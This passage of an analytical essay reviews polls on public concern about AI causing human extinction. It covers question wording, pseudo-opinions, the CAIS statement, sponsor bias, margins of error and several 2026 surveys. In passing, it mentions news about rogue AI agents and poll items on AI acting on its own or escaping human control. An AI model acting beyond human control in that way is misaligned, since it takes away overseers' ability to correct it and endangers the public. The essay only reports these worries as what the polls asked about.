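The team drew up 20 categories based on a pilot study and earlier research. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model assigned each answer to a category and rated how well it fitted, then checked each assignment separately. People then reviewed the results and corrected any errors. The team excluded respondents who typed nonsense more than once, and weighted the rest to match British adults on age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election.

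Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%, natural disasters at 10%, and AI at 9%. The order depends partly on how the team grouped the answers. It counted war in general separately from nuclear weapons. When it combined them, 75% of people had named at least one, which put war ahead of climate change. The AI category covered robots and artificial intelligence, but the team put answers that mentioned only "technology" in a different category, so the 9% may leave out a few people who had AI in mind.

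The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, had asked a similar open question, and its results were close to this, at about 7% in the US and 11% in the Netherlands. YouGov gave respondents a list that included AI, and 17% picked it. Nearly all the British respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average. That difference should have made AI's percentage higher in the survey without a list. AI made up about 3% of all the causes people typed and 8% or 9% of all those they picked from YouGov's list.

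Rethink Priorities offers two tentative explanations. AI may not occur to people until they see it on a list, and then it seems plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that it looks silly, until seeing it on the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The year between the polls is unlikely to be the reason, because concern about AI was probably rising.

In April 2023, Elsey and Moss tried to measure self-censorship by asking respondents what share of Americans would call extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. They reasoned that people who would be embarrassed to admit a belief may still report honestly how common it is. Respondents chose from ranges such as 0% to 10%, so the team fitted a smooth curve to their choices to estimate an average. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% of respondents who expressed the belief themselves.

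This is weak evidence that a few people hid their belief. The most common guess was 0% to 10%, which is correct if 9% is the true share. Guesses about a small share also have more room to be too high than too low, which raises the average even if nobody is hiding anything. A more serious problem is that people who conceal this belief from pollsters may also conceal it from their neighbours, who then can't report how common it is. Elsey and Moss acknowledge that they can't tell self-censorship from misjudgement of other people's views.

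### Worry and concern

YouGov also asked how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was the same in both its April polls, although YouGov had removed earlier questions that might have primed people to think badly of AI. Elsey and Moss object that "concerned" can mean several things. One person might mean that extinction is likely, another that it would be terrible if it happened, and another that the thought keeps them awake. Moss later made the same criticism of a Monmouth poll in comments on *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023). Monmouth had found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

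Elsey and Moss therefore asked about likelihood and feeling in separate questions. They measured feeling with their question about worry in daily life, and only 28% worried at least a fair amount. That is well below YouGov's 46% for concern about extinction, even though Elsey and Moss's question covered every kind of harm from AI, including lost jobs. Many people who express concern when a pollster raises the subject evidently don't think about it much otherwise.

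The separation was a good idea, but daily worry is a demanding standard, because people can think a danger is serious and want the government to act without worrying about it every day. Elsey and Moss had no comparable figures for other issues, so it is hard to say whether 28% is low. They also found that worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. The worry question therefore mostly measures general unease about AI, not fear of extinction.

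### People who fear both kinds of harm

Rethink Priorities' best evidence on wording comes from a split-ballot experiment in the second wave of Pulse. The team showed 2,818 people several opinions about AI and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from -3 to +3. Half saw a statement that put ethical problems such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy ahead of more speculative harms. The other half saw the same ethical concerns stated without that comparison.

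Average agreement with the statement about ethics was 1.0 when it included the dismissal of speculative harms and 1.4 when it didn't. The two groups should otherwise have differed only by chance, so the 0.4-point difference is much easier to interpret than any gap with YouGov or Monmouth.

This helps explain why, in the first wave, people who agreed with putting ethics ahead of speculation were also more likely to agree that AI could pose a significant danger to humanity. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It should have been negative if the public were divided into two camps, as campaigners on AI ethics and on extinction risk sometimes are. Removing the dismissal in the second wave made the relationship stronger. Many people in the first wave seem to have responded to the part about bias and privacy, and either paid less attention to the comparison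 or accepted it reluctantly.

A tendency to agree with everything could produce some of that correlation, but people who agreed with the risk statements were less likely to agree that AI development should speed up. So most people who agreed with the risk statements were probably expressing real unease about AI in general. The experiment can't show whether many people became slightly less favourable or a minority objected strongly to the dismissal.

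Research on persuasion supports this. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments, which involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that funders and regulators could be distracted from those harms even if the public is not.

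### The CAIS statement and reasons for rejecting it

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities showed people the CAIS statement and asked whether they agreed with it and whether they supported it. It estimated that 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. The neutral share was 12% for agreement and 18% for support.

Everyone answered both questions, in random order. This guards against order effects, as does the randomised answer scale. Neither tests the statement's wording, since everyone read the same sentence. Rethink Priorities also warns that agreeing with the statement may not mean supporting any particular policy.

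To find out why people disagreed, Moss and Sleegers recruited 1,101 new respondents on Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and Moss then reviewed them. A comment could count towards several themes, but only those it explicitly expressed. For instance, "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as a claim that AI won't cause extinction.

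The most common theme, in 36% of these comments, was that other priorities mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. Far fewer said that humans would keep control of AI (8.8%) or dismissed the risk as science fiction (2.9%).

The wording of the statement probably inflated the first of these figures. It places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. Some of them might favour action on AI if nobody asked them to rank it with nuclear war. Younger respondents mentioned other priorities more often than older respondents did (43.3% against 27.8%), and climate change, which the statement leaves out, came up particularly often.

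The percentages are also easy to misread. One commenter took the 23.4% to mean that only 23% of people doubted that AI could cause extinction. Moss replied that the figure was a share of those who disagreed with the statement, and that others might have the same doubt without giving it as their reason. The sample was small, and the team did not weight it to match the population. People may also not know why they hold an opinion and come up with a reason only when asked. If so, answering their stated objection wouldn't change their minds.

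Moss and Sleegers therefore called for experiments that compare different messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports one with 1,063 respondents. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least. That is useful to campaigners, but it concerns what moves people to act rather than what they believe. To learn how much the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war affected the 59%, a pollster would have to show half a sample the CAIS statement without that comparison. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published such a test.

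## Whether polls of public concern about AI can be trusted

Critics have raised four objections to polls that show public concern about AI, and careful wording does not remove all of them. Respondents may have no opinion to report, may not care much about the opinion they hold, or may picture a different technology from the one the pollster had in mind. The pollster may also have a stake in the result.

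### Answers from people with no opinion

A pseudo-opinion is an answer that someone makes up on the spot. Rethink Priorities cites the classic demonstration, *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980). The political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had one.

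People seem likely to give such answers about human extinction from AI. After YouGov found in 2023 that 46% of Americans were concerned about it, a commenter on an online forum objected that the public had no opinions on the matter yet, so any result would depend entirely on framing. YouGov pointed out that its second, reworked poll had also found 46%. The survey company Conjointly asked the same question and got similar results.

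That counters the claim that poll results depend entirely on framing, but a stable percentage doesn't prove that individuals have stable views. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, about 50% would say yes each time, even though about half of all respondents would change their answer from one poll to the next.

A better test is to ask the same people twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did this with 89 people who came to a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who gave the talk, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Before and after the hour-long event, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and rated their confidence in their answer.

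Beforehand, the median answer was 40% to 60%, and only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their estimate. Afterwards, the median was 60% to 80%, and 28% were that confident. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while eight of the ten self-described experts kept the same estimate.

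These people chose to attend a talk about extinction, so their estimates can't represent the public's. Their lack of confidence is more informative, because if few people in such an interested audience trust their own estimates, the average survey respondent probably has even less reason to. Yet 93% of the same audience agreed with the CAIS statement before the talk, 73% of them strongly, so people can be sure that a risk deserves attention while having little idea how large it is.

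Numerical estimates are therefore the weakest evidence of what the public believes. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noted in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* that one survey found a median extinction risk of 1% by 2100 and another found 15%. It argued that the public's true estimate must be well below 15% because people rank several other dangers higher. That doesn't follow, since people might give those dangers even higher numbers. Still, the medians differ fifteenfold, so neither is safe to quote as the public's estimate.

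Broader expressions of concern are more likely to reflect real opinions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and its recent polling, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Random answers would not produce that pattern. Some liberals may simply be reacting against President Trump, who dismisses the danger, but their concern would still be a real opinion.

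### Wide but shallow concern

A person can honestly tell a pollster that AI might end humanity yet give it no thought when voting. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

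Those figures imply that, of every 100 voters, about 2 of the 27 who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7%. Among the other 73, about 4 did, or 5%. Rounding makes both percentages approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

AI's low ranking may not mean that voters are unconcerned, since someone worried about prices and health care has already filled both places on the list. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. The comparison is plausible, but someone could use it to explain away a low ranking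 for almost any issue.

The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also suggests that this concern is shallow, because existential risk was the weakest of its six themes. The Seismic Foundation and its partners ran the test in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Forcing a choice stops people from rating everything highly, but it only ranks the messages, so even the lowest-ranked one may persuade people. Existential risk did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

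The writers campaign on AI and openly want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to find out which messages work, but also to favour the strategy they already recommend. They measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone then signed a petition or phoned a politician.

Willingness to accept drawbacks is a separate matter, and pollsters have mostly asked about mild ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. But for anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, a slowdown is a benefit. Fox News asked voters about a harder trade-off in December 2025, and 8 in 10 still preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. Neither question asked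 respondents to give up anything of their own. A tougher question would ask whether they'd accept higher bills or the loss of a chatbot they use every week.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In 2025 two large pollsters gave conflicting impressions of what Americans think about AI. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and people split almost evenly, 42% to 41%. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, and 50% were more concerned while 10% were more excited. Both results can be right, because someone who finds a chatbot useful at work but fears for her daughter's job could tell Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited.

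For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven tried to find out what people had in mind when they responded to the Ipsos statement. In October 2025 the firm put the statement to 500 US adults and then had an AI interviewer question them about their answers. Most had been thinking of their own lives, and of these 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who had instead considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

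Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. Its data can't support that, because the firm didn't assign respondents to think about society. People who already dislike AI may be more likely to bring up lost jobs. The replication also matches the Ipsos result less closely than the firm suggests, since 20% of its respondents disagreed with the statement, about half the share Ipsos found. An experiment that randomly assigned people to answer about their own lives or about the country would show how much the frame matters.

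Many other polls share this problem. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that "AI" may mean a chatbot, a self-driving car or a medical algorithm, and that researchers have rarely checked whether their questions measure what they intend. In the database behind the review, 88% of survey questions concern what people know or think, 4% concern feelings and 7% concern behaviour, so few measure how salient AI is to people. Only 18% of the surveys with information on sampling used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustment. Rethink Priorities' adjusted samples are better than these unadjusted ones.

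The exact term used in a poll may matter less than critics fear. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 survey that asked people which applications used the technology. Their answers were much the same whether the question mentioned AI, robots or both. Questions about extinction also tend to specify "advanced" or "future" AI, so few people can be thinking of everyday tools like autocorrect when they answer.

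They can still disagree about who would do the harm. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A poll that finds widespread fear of AI as a threat to survival may therefore be measuring fear of terrorists or governments using AI as well as fear of losing control of it.

### Pollsters with an interest in the answer

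Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, paid for the first wave of Pulse. AI Impacts warned in 2023 that Rethink Priorities and two other pollsters "may have agendas too". Rethink Priorities also withheld the results of three questions from its June 2023 poll. Leaving out results can mislead readers even if every published figure is accurate, and outsiders can't tell whether those three would have changed the overall impression the poll gives.

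In the polls' favor, the team publishes its wording, its exclusions and its doubts about its own samples. It warned readers against its most quotable number, the 26% mean. It also published findings that don't help anyone trying to show that the public fears AI, such as the 4% who chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction. It found 59% agreement with the CAIS statement. Kestin and Soares report that 70% agreed when YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 voters in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The difference may come from the samples or the answer options, but it doesn't suggest that Rethink Priorities was inflating concern.

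The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints the questions from its June 2026 poll in full, which makes it easier to see how a sponsor's choices affect a result. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. Between 82% and 86% agreed with three statements about controlling AI, which were presented without counterarguments. One statement combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with a call for Congress to address it, so a person who doubted the risk but saw no harm in congressional attention had no suitable answer.

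Support was lower for proposals that came with arguments from both sides, ranging from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for compulsory safety tests before release. These are different policies, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. But the institute's methodology describes balanced framing and policy options that mostly come with their strongest objection. Its most impressive figures, including the 86% who want a guaranteed "off switch" at the front of its report, came from questions that left that objection out.

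The choice of alternative mattered even more. When the institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's systems and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the same ban and 66% chose the safety measures. A campaigner could truthfully report either that most voters prefer a ban or that only a fifth do. The institute deserves credit for publishing both results and for interpreting the first as a rejection of having no rules.

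### The polls of 2026

If sponsors or opt-in panels were creating the concern, it should shrink in polls by organisations that sample at random and don't campaign on AI. In one such poll, by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, most Americans said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center got almost the same result in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The university fully funds Quinnipiac's polls, in which live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, sometimes with web surveys sent by text message (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Participant Privacy Notice*). The news site Politico used an online poll by the London firm Public First, whose results appear in The Express Tribune's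 *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | Panel recruited at random by post | Whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace", or "not sure" | 63% too quickly |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
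| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with answers including "almost certain", "significant" and "moderate" | 63% at least moderate |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right" | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults, normally by random telephone calls | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

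Polls with different methods and sponsors give largely similar results on the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll that used an opt-in panel and ended on 1 June, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Pew and AP-NORC results also offer a rough test for pseudo-opinions. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while 99% of AP-NORC's respondents chose one of its three answers. Pew's "too fast" figure was not clearly lower than AP-NORC's, as it should have been if people without a view had been inflating that answer. Pew's figures were lower for the other answers, with 19% calling the pace about right, compared with AP-NORC's 27%, and 2% calling it too slow, compared with 8%. Real change in the seven months between the polls could have hidden some effect, but the agreement is reassuring.

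The extinction figures range from 27% to 73%, and differences between the questions explain much of that range. A person who puts the risk at one in ten can be somewhat concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten survival, call the risk moderate, and still deny that extinction is likely. The Argument also polled before the September news about rogue AI agents and before several AI company leaders called for a slowdown, so some opinions may have changed between polls. Plotting these figures together as a trend would be misleading.

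Support for a pause depends just as much on the options offered. Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, which 47% chose. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a May 2026 YouGov survey weighted by gender, age, race and education, likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Most people favored caution in all of these polls except Politico's, where slightly less than half did, but a majority supports a halt only when the milder choice is left out.

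The published margins of error are not comparable. Politico's 2.2 points is what a simple random sample of 2,064 people would give (0.98 ÷ √2,064), with no allowance for weighting. AP-NORC reports 2.9 points for a slightly larger sample because it accounts for weighting, which makes some people count more than others and so makes the estimate less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.68 for its poll of February and March 2026, which means that its 1,330 respondents gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 792, for a margin of 3.5 points.

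The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys have the best design for following opinion through the year. The summer survey repeated the core questions from the late-winter one, and both used a probability-based panel, so a switch of panel can't have produced a false trend, as it might have in Rethink Priorities' figures on worry. If the summer survey's margin of error was similar to the late-winter survey's 3.5 points, the margin for a change between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, and smaller shifts could be due to chance.

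Polls conflict on whether younger or older adults are more concerned about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's opt-in poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. YouGov also found younger adults slightly more relaxed about the pace of AI. But Ortutay and Sanders report an AP-NORC poll that found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and older. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and the largest rise in any age group. The polls asked different questions, and young people may find AI both exciting and harmful. Still, AP-NORC and Gallup recruit their panels at random, and Pew has found opt-in polls much less reliable on young adults, so the AP-NORC and Gallup results are the better guide to what young people think.
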